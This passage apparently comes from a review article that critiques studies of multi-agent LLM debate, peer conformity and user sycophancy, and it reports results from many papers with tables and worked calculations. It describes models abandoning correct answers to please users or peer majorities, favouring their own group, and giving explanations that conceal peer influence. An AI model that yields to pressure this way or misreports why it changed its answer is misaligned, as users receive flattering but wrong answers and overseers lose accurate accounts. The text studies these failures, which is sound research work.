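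If agents abandon a right answer with probability *v* and correct a wrong one with probability *r*, a round raises average accuracy only when the share of agents who are right beforehand is below *r* / (*r* + *v*). Here that threshold is 25 / 45, or 56%. Qwen's agents on MMLU-Hard lost 12.9% of their right answers in the last round and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. These rates put the threshold at 59.4%, and the agents finished the round at 59.9%. There was therefore hardly any gain for the vote to cancel, although Bertalanič and Fortuna call the exchange net-constructive and infer that the vote must have cancelled the agents' gains.

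Agents also change their answers without being influenced by other agents. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debaters abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in the last round, and agents that saw only their own work abandoned 6.2%, so nearly all of that loss would have occurred without a debate. Experiments that report switches can't separate peer influence from ordinary instability unless they include a comparison group that answers again without seeing other agents' work.

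Wynn and colleagues found that in groups of three, more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept a right answer through the first round were also less likely to keep it through the second. Promising the agents a reward for correct answers did not reduce these losses. These debates therefore did worse than the martingale model, in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

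### Measuring collapse

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer among their peers, and call this sycophancy. But in the same setting, agreement among Qwen's agents rose only from 87.2% before they read anything from one another to 90.1% after the debate. In the add-on tests, the measure counts every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that never changed their answers. Such a measure can't show how much of the agreement is sycophancy toward peers.

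They also measure an "oracle gap", the share of questions on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong. With Llama on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 points after self-correction, even though the vote was more accurate after self-correction. Debate narrowed the gap by removing correct minority answers, rather than by getting more of them chosen. Some of those answers would also have been lucky guesses, since the test has four options, so the gap overstates how much knowledge the group discarded.

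*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*. Among questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right, this is the share on which the group doesn't end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. The name is a little misleading, because the rate also counts disagreements that never end. For example, if two out of three agents are right throughout, the case counts as a collapse even though the majority is correct. When a judge decides, the rate is the share of these questions that the judge gets wrong.

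Yao and colleagues used larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, and ran five rounds. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The table compares groups that had a Qwen majority with the best single member:

| Group and test | Best single member | Open debate | Collapse rate in open debate | Debate with a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
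| Three Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 72.8% |
| Two Qwen and one Llama, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% | 74.2% |
| Two Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| Three Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% | 86.1% |
| Two Qwen and one Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 85.9% | 43.3% | 86.7% |

The groups of three beat a single answer by six or seven points on MMLU-Pro. However, three agents over five rounds write at least fifteen answers, and Yao and colleagues did not compare the groups with a vote among that many independent answers. The improvement from two agents to three also suggests that much of the gain came from voting, since two agents that disagree have no majority. This may also be why a judge helped pairs most.

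To find out why disagreements collapsed, they had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and score from 0 to 100 how far each agent merely echoed the others. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 on CommonsenseQA. That fits sycophancy toward peers, but both measures come from the same transcripts, so an agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one will tend to score high, whatever made it switch.

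Yao and colleagues then gave the agents personas on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. The researchers recommend mixing the two personas, but the evidence for this is thin. In pairs of Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations. In pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both agents were combative. Even the best of these settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, was less accurate than a single Qwen agent (85.5%). Changing the judge's persona made little difference.

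### Strong agents in weak company

Mixing models can put a good one in a minority. Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose accuracies on MMLU when working alone were 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0%. They compared the vote on the agents' first answers with the vote after two rounds of debate:

| Group of three, on MMLU | Best member alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
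| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 82.6% | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 82.6% | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| One of each | 82.6% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 55.6% | 40.0% | 28.0% |

Across ten groups and three tests, debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 cases and raised it in nine. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but on CommonsenseQA accuracy fell in all ten groups. This is a poor result for debate because it used nine answers, while the baseline vote used only the three initial ones.

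In the group with one of each model, discussion raised the score by 5.6 points, but the group still scored 19 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Reporting only the improvement would have hidden the fact that the user was better off with GPT-4o-mini alone. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) focus on this comparison in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, which Qian cites for cases in which a team does worse than its expert member.

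In a small add-on test, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models can hurt or help debate. Five Qwen and five Llama agents answered only 33.7% of GSM-Hard problems correctly after debating, compared with 58.8% for ten Qwen agents. But five Llama and five Ministral agents reached 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama and 20.7% for Ministral in same-model debates. The same mixed team scored 50.0% with self-correction, so the exchange itself seems to have helped. On MMLU-Hard, however, this team scored lower after debate (48.0%) than after self-correction (54.5%), and each figure rests on one run of 100 questions.

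### Models as judges

Developers also use models to decide which of two answers is better, for instance to produce feedback for training. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes these verdicts less biased. One model, the judge, gave a verdict, a second critiqued it, and the judge could then revise. They repeated each comparison after swapping the order of the two answers, padding one of them or adding that most people prefer one, none of which should affect the verdict. In a fourth test, they told the judge to reason through the task first. The score is the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

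Consistency fell sharply after the first exchange. When DeepSeek-V3 judged with another copy of itself as critic, 82% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped before debate, and 72% did afterwards. Consistency neither recovered nor fell significantly further in later rounds. The pattern held for all nine pairings of judge and critic, which also included Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

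Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. That may be right, but their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which may just have made the judge's verdicts less stable. Unstable verdicts would lower consistency on all four tests even if the judge didn't favour long or popular answers. Running the identical comparison twice would show how much of the drop in consistency is noise.

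A design without discussion did better. Several models judged independently, then a final model read their verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own. Overall, consistency stayed within about two points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the final verdict after reading four first verdicts, including its own, its consistency under swapping rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two data sets. The final model could still use the others' reasons, but the first judges could not influence one another.

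### Where debate helped

Six of the nine gains from debate that Wynn and colleagues found were on GSM8K, where a reader can check each line of working. Debate did worst on CommonsenseQA. One question there is about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating" are separate options. No calculation settles that choice, so an agent that defers to the majority has little to check the majority's answer against.

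It also helps if the agents make different mistakes, as the team of Llama and Ministral agents did on GSM-Hard. Ma and colleagues give another example, using a critic they had modified so that the order of answers couldn't affect it. When GPT-4o-mini judged with an ordinary copy of itself as critic, its consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 79% to 65% after three rounds on one data set. With the modified critic, it rose to 83%. Llama-3.3-70B benefited less, ending about level with its score without debate on one data set and below it on the other.

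Finally, the agents need to recognise a good correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, a vote on the first answers scored 86%, self-correction 87% and debate 90%. The agents rarely changed their answers, and when they did, they corrected errors several times as often as they introduced them. On GSM-Hard, however, debate scored 72.0% and self-correction 73.6%. They tested only one model on 100 questions per test, so debate's three-point gain over self-correction on MMLU-Hard is worth following up but is only tentative evidence.

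None of these conditions is enough. Ministral's agents lost 70% of their right answers in the last round of debate on GSM-Hard problems, even though the problems could be checked line by line.

### What carries over to the models of 2026

None of the accuracy experiments described in detail here used a 2026 frontier model. Most used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger ones, such as Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind the current frontier, and Yao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode turned off. The rates at which these agents abandoned right answers are therefore not reliable estimates for current systems.

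The evidence on scale is mixed. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their GSM-Hard test with Qwen2.5-32B, agreement after debate rose to 96.5%, and debate trailed self-correction by 4.4 points, about twice the gap for the 7B model. More capable models of that kind may therefore settle even faster. But the thinking model changed only 2 to 6% of its answers per round, compared with 20 to 70% for the ordinary small models. The agents in Qian's committees, which included versions of GPT-5.6, also seldom changed their answers, but they were answering opinion questions, which can't show whether they would have moved towards the truth.

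Stronger models also leave less for a group to improve. *PACE* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one that measured correlated errors), which compared 260 configurations of agents that use tools. Adding agents helped less as the single model got better, and made results worse once the single model could do about 45% of the tasks alone. That threshold covers many ways of dividing up work, so it may not apply to debate. *PACE* also reports that Tran and Kiela (2026) compared debate with a single agent using the same budget of thinking tokens, and found that the single agent did as well or better on reasoning tests.

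Debate between frontier models still needs to be compared with a single model given the same compute, because the single model can also use that compute to reason for longer, answer again or take a majority vote over several answers.

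## Experiments on whether a group of agents resists a mistaken user

The debates described so far began with a neutral question. When the user's message contains a wrong answer, a group of agents that votes can in theory be more sycophantic than any one of its members. Few researchers have measured this directly, and fewer have compared the group with the simplest alternative, a single model with a better prompt.

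### Six agents and a user who is always wrong

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Too Polite to Disagree*. They had six open models discuss MMLU questions on five subjects, including professional law and elementary mathematics. Two were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. The user always claimed that a wrong option was right, and each agent replied with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". In the first round, the agents judged the claim alone. In each of the next four, they read it again along with their peers' latest verdicts, but saw neither their own previous verdict nor any arguments.

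To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Kasprova and colleagues also asked each model the question neutrally, with four options and no opinion from the user. Their measure of *stance-change sycophancy* is the share of questions on which the model called the user correct, counting only questions where its neutral answer differed from the user's claim.

Suppose a model's neutral answer matches the user's wrong option on 20 of 100 questions. If it later agrees with the user on 18 of those 20 and on 12 of the other 80, it agrees with the user 30% of the time. Its stance-change sycophancy is 12 / 80, or 15%, because that measure includes only the questions where its neutral answer differed from the user's.

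The measure is imperfect because choosing among four options is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. A model that tends to accept any proposed answer, whether or not it comes from a user, would look sycophantic, and none of the experiment's conditions checked for this tendency.

When the models worked alone, stance-change sycophancy was zero for most combinations of model and subject. The main exception was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had high rates in mathematics and machine learning. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed near zero throughout.

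The agents' accuracy fell over the rounds of discussion. The martingale model, in which agents exchange bare verdicts, predicts no change on average, so this group did worse than the theory predicts. The sycophantic agents may have influenced the others, but some of the decline may also come from repetition, because the agents reread the user's claim in every round. No comparison group reread the claim without seeing its peers' answers.

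Because the user was always wrong, accuracy in this experiment is the share of "incorrect" verdicts. The largest Qwen model almost never agreed with the user when it worked alone, so its accuracy was already close to perfect, and a developer with these six models would have done well to use that one and skip the discussion. However, a model that rejected every claim would also get a perfect score. The experiment would need trials in which the user is right to distinguish good judgement from a tendency to reject claims.

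### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

Kasprova and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy, which was to give every agent a ranking of its peers by sycophancy. They scored each model on a separate set of 250 questions and labelled the peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". They tried scores based on the models' solo answers, scores from the end of a pilot discussion, and scores that rose each time a model switched to the user's side during the pilot.

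The solo scores, which are the simplest to compute, worked best, raising the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points over plain discussion. The smallest Llama model gained most, at 22%, and only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no significant improvement. With rankings, accuracy rose over the rounds and then levelled off. In a repeat on 15 new subjects, the old scores raised accuracy by 14 points.

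The ranking may have helped because agents could see whom to distrust, but the prompt that included it may also have revealed the answer. In that prompt, agents read that a sycophantic agent had been likely to validate "the user's incorrect stance" in past cases. The plain discussion prompt had no such phrase, and "incorrect" was always the right reply in this experiment.

Random rankings help separate the effect of information about the peers from the effect of the wording, because they come with the same kind of explanation but contain no such information. They generally reduced sycophancy too, though by less than the real rankings, and their effects on accuracy were mixed. So the information about peers probably contributed, but some of the 10.5 points may be due to the wording. A run in which the user was right half the time would show how much.

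Kasprova and colleagues also argue that the rankings let the larger, more reliable models lead the smaller ones, but their own figures give this limited support. Whenever an agent changed its verdict, they credited every peer that had held the new verdict in the previous round. The largest Qwen model's share of the credit, averaged over the other five agents, was about 20% both without rankings and with the solo-score rankings. With those rankings, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share fell from about 20% to 15%, while the smallest Qwen model's rose from about 18% to 22%. The Llama models did lose influence over the other agents, but mostly to another small model.

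### The same rebuttal in a follow-up or side by side

Kim and Khashabi's results in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) may explain why some group designs work, although their study used no group. They asked why models often drop a correct answer when a user objects, even though developers rely on the same models to judge which of two conflicting answers is better. The two tasks seem similar, so the difference may come from how the disagreement is presented.

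Several models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets, and the researchers collected pairs of answers that disagreed. In the first condition, a model gave its answer and then received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user. In the second, the same model read both answers in a single message and judged which was more accurate. The model's original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the rebuttal was right in the rest.

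| Model | Right answers abandoned, follow-up | Right answers abandoned, side by side | Wrong answers corrected, follow-up | Wrong answers corrected, side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
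| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models abandoned fewer right answers when both sides appeared together, and for the Llama models the rate fell by nearly half. GPT-4o mini abandoned more. But the side-by-side layout also made models less likely to accept a good correction, so much of the effect is a general drop in how often they switch answers.

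How much the layout helps therefore depends on how often the user is wrong. Suppose that a model which rejects the rebuttal keeps its original answer. If the model is right in half of its disagreements with users, the average rates in the table give a final accuracy of 60.6% after a follow-up and 62.3% side by side, which is hardly a difference. If the model is right in 80% of the disagreements, the figures are 57.1% and 66.3%. (In that case it would do better still to ignore the user, which would leave it at 80%.)

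Tone mattered even more than layout. When the follow-up was only "The answer should be C", models abandoned 75.7% of their right answers. When a formally worded message gave the same answer, also without reasons, and asked the model to assess it, they abandoned 16.4%. Some models may have treated "should be" as an instruction rather than been persuaded, which would still be a failure from the user's point of view.

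Not all of the yielding was sycophantic. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the reasoning in 319 pairs without knowing which rebuttals had succeeded. On average, it rated successful rebuttals as slightly better reasoned than the answers they replaced.

This suggests a simpler explanation for any success of a multi-agent system. A system that collects an answer and an objection and shows both to a fresh judge changes how the answers are presented as well as the number of agents. To attribute the success to the extra agents, a researcher would have to show that they do better than one model that reads its own answer and the user's answer side by side.

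### Timing, wording and ownership

The two layouts differ in several ways at once. In a follow-up, the model has already committed to an answer, and the rebuttal comes later and is the user's own. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined timing separately by auditing SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with those made afterwards. The original SycEval paper had reported that models yielded more to early objections.

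Gupta and colleagues noticed that in the two mildest versions, the early objection named an answer ("I think the answer is B") and the late one didn't. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to almost 50 points. When both objections named an answer, the result reversed in three of five conditions. Llama-3.1-8B followed an early objection 33 points less often than a late one on multiple-choice questions and 14 points less often in free-form answers, and Qwen2.5-3B followed an early objection 14 points less often. Qwen3-4B showed no reversal.

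Having already answered seems to make some small models more likely to yield to an objection, but the effect varies by model. In the same study, moving the instruction on reply format from the objection to the question raised yielding by 19 points in one model and lowered it by 8 in another. Both changes are larger than many of the gains that researchers credit to extra agents.

Ownership may be the most important of these factors. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over washing up, with a separate account from each party. The model always read both accounts together and had to pick a side. The researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one the prompt called "my side". Although these disputes have no correct verdict,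 a fair judge's verdict shouldn't depend on which party is asking.

Both models' preferences depended heavily on which position was the user's. When a position became the user's, GPT-4.1's preference for it rose by an average of 9.3 logits, a logarithmic measure of odds. A shift of that size turns odds of 100 to 1 against a position into odds of more than 100 to 1 in its favour. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 16.1. Every trial presented both accounts, so putting two views side by side doesn't prevent sycophancy as long as the model can identify which view is the user's.

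Telling the models to be fair worked badly. Qwen stayed strongly biased under all three instructions that Christian and Mazor tried. GPT-4.1 remained biased towards the user when told to ignore who was asking or to imagine it didn't know, but became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

A second agent reduced bias more than any of the instructions had, provided that it didn't know which side was the user's. The researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", put the dispute to a fresh copy of the same model, and showed the copy's verdict to the original. The original usually accepted the verdict. Some bias remained because the original was more likely to accept a verdict that favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of those verdicts and 76% of the others.

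The copy can't favour a party it can't identify, so the simplest fix is to skip the original and give the user the copy's verdict. This would use a single model with an edited prompt. The editing is the difficult part, because the researchers prepared the anonymous versions themselves. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to consult a copy, they rarely did, and they often left out information the copy needed.

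### A critic that can veto the answer

Another approach is to have a second agent inspect the assistant's draft answer, as Shah (2026) did in *The Silicon Mirror*. A classifier first scores the user's messages for signs of pressure, such as how strongly the user seems to expect agreement and whether they cite invented research. If the risk score passes 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system instructs the model to put accuracy before agreeableness. A critic, which is a separate call to a model, can then reject the draft and require a rewrite up to twice.

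Shah ran the system on 437 scenarios built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In each, a user asserted the misconception with growing insistence over three turns. The comparison included a plain instruction to be truthful:

| Share of sycophantic replies | No intervention | "Be truthful" prompt | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
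| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |

The system looks very effective compared with a model given no special instructions, but it offers little improvement over the one-line prompt. On Claude, the prompt produced nine sycophantic replies and the full system produced six, a difference well within chance. On Gemini, the prompt did better than the full system.

Shah reports that the classifier, developed on conversations with Claude, gave the Gemini conversations low risk scores of about 0.36, so the critic never had the power to demand rewrites. Gemini's fall from 46.0% to 14.2% must therefore come from the system's default instructions to correct errors gently, and is not evidence about critics. The critic may also have had little effect on Claude's result, since the system reached the threshold in only 7 of 100 TruthfulQA scenarios in a separate check.

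Shah argues that the system's remaining improvement over the prompt on Claude is worth the added complexity where a single sycophantic answer could do harm, but the experiment doesn't show a reliable difference between the two. Although each model judged its own replies, this is less of a concern because Gemini agreed with all but one of Claude's judgments when it rejudged 150 of Claude's replies.

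### Blind arbitration between opposed models

A third agent can also choose between two others. In *Durable Evaluation Framework*, Ryan (2026) prompted two models to evaluate a question by opposing standards. Each model argued once without seeing the other's argument. The system then removed anything that identified the source, and a third model weighed the two arguments and wrote the answer. The two advocates could not give in to each other because they never exchanged replies.

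On 200 questions from a sycophancy benchmark, an ordinary single model was right 18.5% of the time. Two models simply told to oppose each other were right 29.0% of the time, and blind arbitration reached 48.5%. A version that set a defender of the consensus against a dissenter reached 53.0%, but Ryan treats it only as a check that the method can work. The dissenter had the advantage on every question in this benchmark.

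The same problem affects any test in which the user is always wrong, because an agent built to contradict users is then always right to disagree. The 19.5-point lead over instructed opposition is more interesting because it suggests that giving the agents different standards of judgement helps more than telling them to disagree, although the arbitration and the hidden identities may also have contributed.

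Ryan's two baselines do not include a single model that received the question with the user's identity removed, or one strongly instructed to put accuracy first. Given the results of Christian and Mazor, removing the identity could account for much of the gain without any arguing. Even the best version was wrong on nearly half the questions. Ryan estimates that habits from the models' initial training limit performance on about 40% of the questions, and prompts alone may not fix this.

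### How far one model can get

Better baselines aren't hard to build. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), for example, compares its own method with two system messages, a gentle one and an assertive one that includes the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree."

Such instructions can have large effects on factual questions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave one model four different personas and had a user repeatedly defend a wrong answer to TruthfulQA questions. The model's final accuracy was 59.6% with no special persona, 81.9% with an objective persona and 8.7% with a strongly sycophantic one. Its scores on neutral exam questions were about the same with all four personas, so the objective persona seems to have helped it keep its correct answers when the user disagreed. The 22-point gain on TruthfulQA came from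 a single agent, though it isn't comparable with the 10.5 points that peer rankings added, because the tasks differ.

A single model can also be made to play the dissenter without being instructed to. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal state. They took directions that other researchers had extracted from models playing a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, and added them to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. On philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, all three roles reduced the models' preference for the user's answer. In Gemma, the average effect was 68% as large as that of a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy, and in Qwen it was 98% as large.

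The sceptic direction cut Gemma's agreement with users from 59.7% to about 50%, but this may not reflect greater resistance to users. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would also score 50%, and Gemma had a strong bias towards the first option. In Qwen, random directions also reduced agreement somewhat. However, steering didn't make Qwen disagree reflexively. In a small test with the sceptic or judge direction, it still gave the right answer to all 16 factual claims, half of which were true.

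Newer models leave less sycophancy for either approach to fix, at least on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three standard probes on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-nano. The probes included pushback on a correct answer and questions with a false premise. Nearly every sycophancy rate was zero, with or without the paper's own prompting method. A debate can't lower a rate of zero, so testing whether a group helps a current model requires harder cases.

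### Personal advice

Shah cites ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests personal advice using posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human respondents. That gap doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since a reply can offer emotional validation and still give an honest verdict.

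Tests with an answer key have the opposite problem. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval passes a correct answer even if it comes with unwarranted praise, and counts a model as sycophantic for correcting an error after a valid objection. Christian and Mazor needed no key because they compared verdicts when the parties swapped places. This method detects favouritism, but a model that gave both parties the same bad advice would pass.

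A single model can also be trained on several viewpoints. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on its own simulation of how the different people affected by a situation would see it. According to the paper, a model trained to push back may start criticising users who did nothing wrong, and the simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes. The paper reports unwarranted criticism of users alongside sycophancy.

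No large test from 2026 seems to have compared a debating group with one well-prompted assistant on personal advice. The disputes that Christian and Mazor wrote come closest, but they include both parties' accounts, while a user asking about a quarrel usually gives only their own. An agent speaking for the absent party then has to guess what that person would say from the user's account alone.

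## Experiments on why agents give in to one another, and what reduces it

An agent in a group can also defer to its peers, whatever the user believes. To find out why, researchers usually script the peers' replies instead of running a live debate. A model answers a question alone, then answers it again after reading the scripted replies, so researchers can change one feature of those replies at a time. Because scripted peers never change their answers, these experiments are better at identifying causes than at predicting how often agents yield in a real debate.

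### How many peers agree, and how reliable they have been

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, modelled their script on Asch's experiments. Six scripted agents answered a multiple-choice reasoning question, and the tested model answered last. In some conditions, the model also saw earlier rounds in which the same six had been consistently right or consistently wrong. The table shows how often models missed a question that they had answered correctly alone:

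| Model | Peers are wrong | Peers are wrong, after being right in earlier rounds | Peers are right, after being wrong in earlier rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The strangest result is in the last column, where all six peers gave the answer that the model had given alone, and the models still abandoned it almost half the time on average. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but if a model drops a right answer because unreliable peers support it, it's doing the opposite. It's also possible that a prompt full of wrong answers makes the model more likely to give another. All three columns include any answers that would have changed on a second attempt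 without peers.

Smaller models yielded more. When six peers were wrong, Qwen2 7B gave up 95.3% of its right answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2 72B. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate fell from 35.3% for the 8B model to 9.2% for the 70B model, but the 405B model did no better than the 70B.

The number of peers who agreed mattered more than the length of the discussion. For Llama 3 70B, the rate in the last column fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when three peers agreed instead of six. Cutting the number of earlier rounds from five to one lowered it by only about seven percentage points.

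Qwen2 72B abandoned its own right answer more often when five previously reliable peers gave a wrong answer and a sixth gave the right one than when all six were wrong (39.9%, up from about 30%). The dissenter had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the model may have treated its support as a reason to doubt the right answer. This may explain the apparent conflict with Asch's experiments, in which subjects erred far less when they had one truthful partner, who had no record of wrong answers.

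Weng and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain answers that had changed under peer influence. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260, so asking agents is a poor way to find out whether they gave in to their peers.

### Who is speaking

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether the identity of the peers matters when their answers stay the same. Twelve open models read seven peers' replies on nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to logical deduction. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and each peer carried a group label. The groups were AI or human, the model's own family or GPT, and an arbitrary "Group Blue" or "Group Green". In some conditions, a correct ally opposed the wrong majority. The table shows how often models dropped their own answer for the majority's wrong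 one:

| Wrong majority | Correct ally | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own group | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Model's own group | Own group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Model's own group | Other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other group | Own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Other group | Other group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

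Models followed their own group more and the other group less. Meaningless colour labels reduced the other group's influence the most, cutting conformity from 13.3% to 4.2%. The exception was labelling the peers as human, which lowered conformity only to 11.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

An ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. An ally from the other group increased conformity to a majority from the model's own group. Models may discount any answer the other group supports, even when it is right.

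The majority was always wrong in this experiment, so ignoring it always helped. A model that ignored outsiders in general would also miss their good corrections, so resisting them isn't the same as good judgement. The effects are also modest compared with those in people. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer's team used as their template, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with one's own group and 8% with the other group.

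Reasoning before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and removed most of the group effects. It requires only extra tokens, but it may also make models less likely to accept good advice. In a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu, cited by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning reduced conformity to a wrong consensus but also lowered acceptance of a correct one.

When the majority was wrong, labelling it "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and labelling it not safety-aligned lowered conformity to 6.2%. A system that shows agents such labels therefore needs to verify them, since an unreliable agent could gain influence just by claiming one.

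### Who sees whom

In most debates, every agent reads all the others' responses. Han and colleagues varied this by letting each of seven agents see responses from between two and six others. The agents judged 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025. All seven ran the same model, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3-70B.

After each round, a formula set each agent's verdict. It multiplies the agent's stated confidence by a self-weight, α, and each neighbour's confidence by 1 − α, and then picks the verdict with more weighted confidence behind it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that a claim is false, its neighbours are each 60% confident that it is true, and α is 0.75. With two neighbours, the share of the weight behind "false" is

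0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1.2) = 0.69

and the agent keeps its verdict. With six neighbours, the share falls to 0.43 and the verdict flips. Part of the effect of seeing more peers is therefore built into the formula and doesn't come from the models.

The models also conformed when α was 1, a setting in which the formula gives no weight to the neighbours but each agent still reads their reports before stating its view. In this setting, GPT-4o agents took an average of 5.0 rounds to reach unanimous agreement when each had two neighbours, and 2.9 rounds when each had six.

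With α at 0.75, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% with two neighbours to 85% with six, so faster agreement didn't reduce accuracy overall. But among the claims the groups got wrong, having more neighbours and a lower self-weight led to more errors that agents held with high confidence. Users who rely on low confidence to spot errors would be more likely to miss these. Han and colleagues report a single model's accuracy (70% for GPT-4o) but not the accuracy of a vote among seven independent agents, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from discussion. The standard errors may be as large as nearly nine points, which makes small differences unreliable.

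In another arrangement, one agent at the top of a hierarchy made the final decision, and it agreed more often with agents that ran its own model. A GPT-3.5 agent at the top agreed with 81% of the verdicts from a GPT-3.5 branch and 69% of those from a GPT-4o branch, although the GPT-4o branch was more accurate. This may be favouritism, but copies of one model would agree more often than different models even if they never read one another's answers.

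### Is preference training the cause?

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people rate highly. People like to hear that they're right, so the model learns to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested whether this also explains yielding to other agents. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.)

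Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they kept only questions on which it gave the right answer a probability above 80% when alone. The model then read arguments for a wrong answer from three other models, followed by a statement that all three agreed. It switched to a wrong answer on 75.75% of the questions. When a user insisted on the same wrong answer, without the other models, it switched on 44%.

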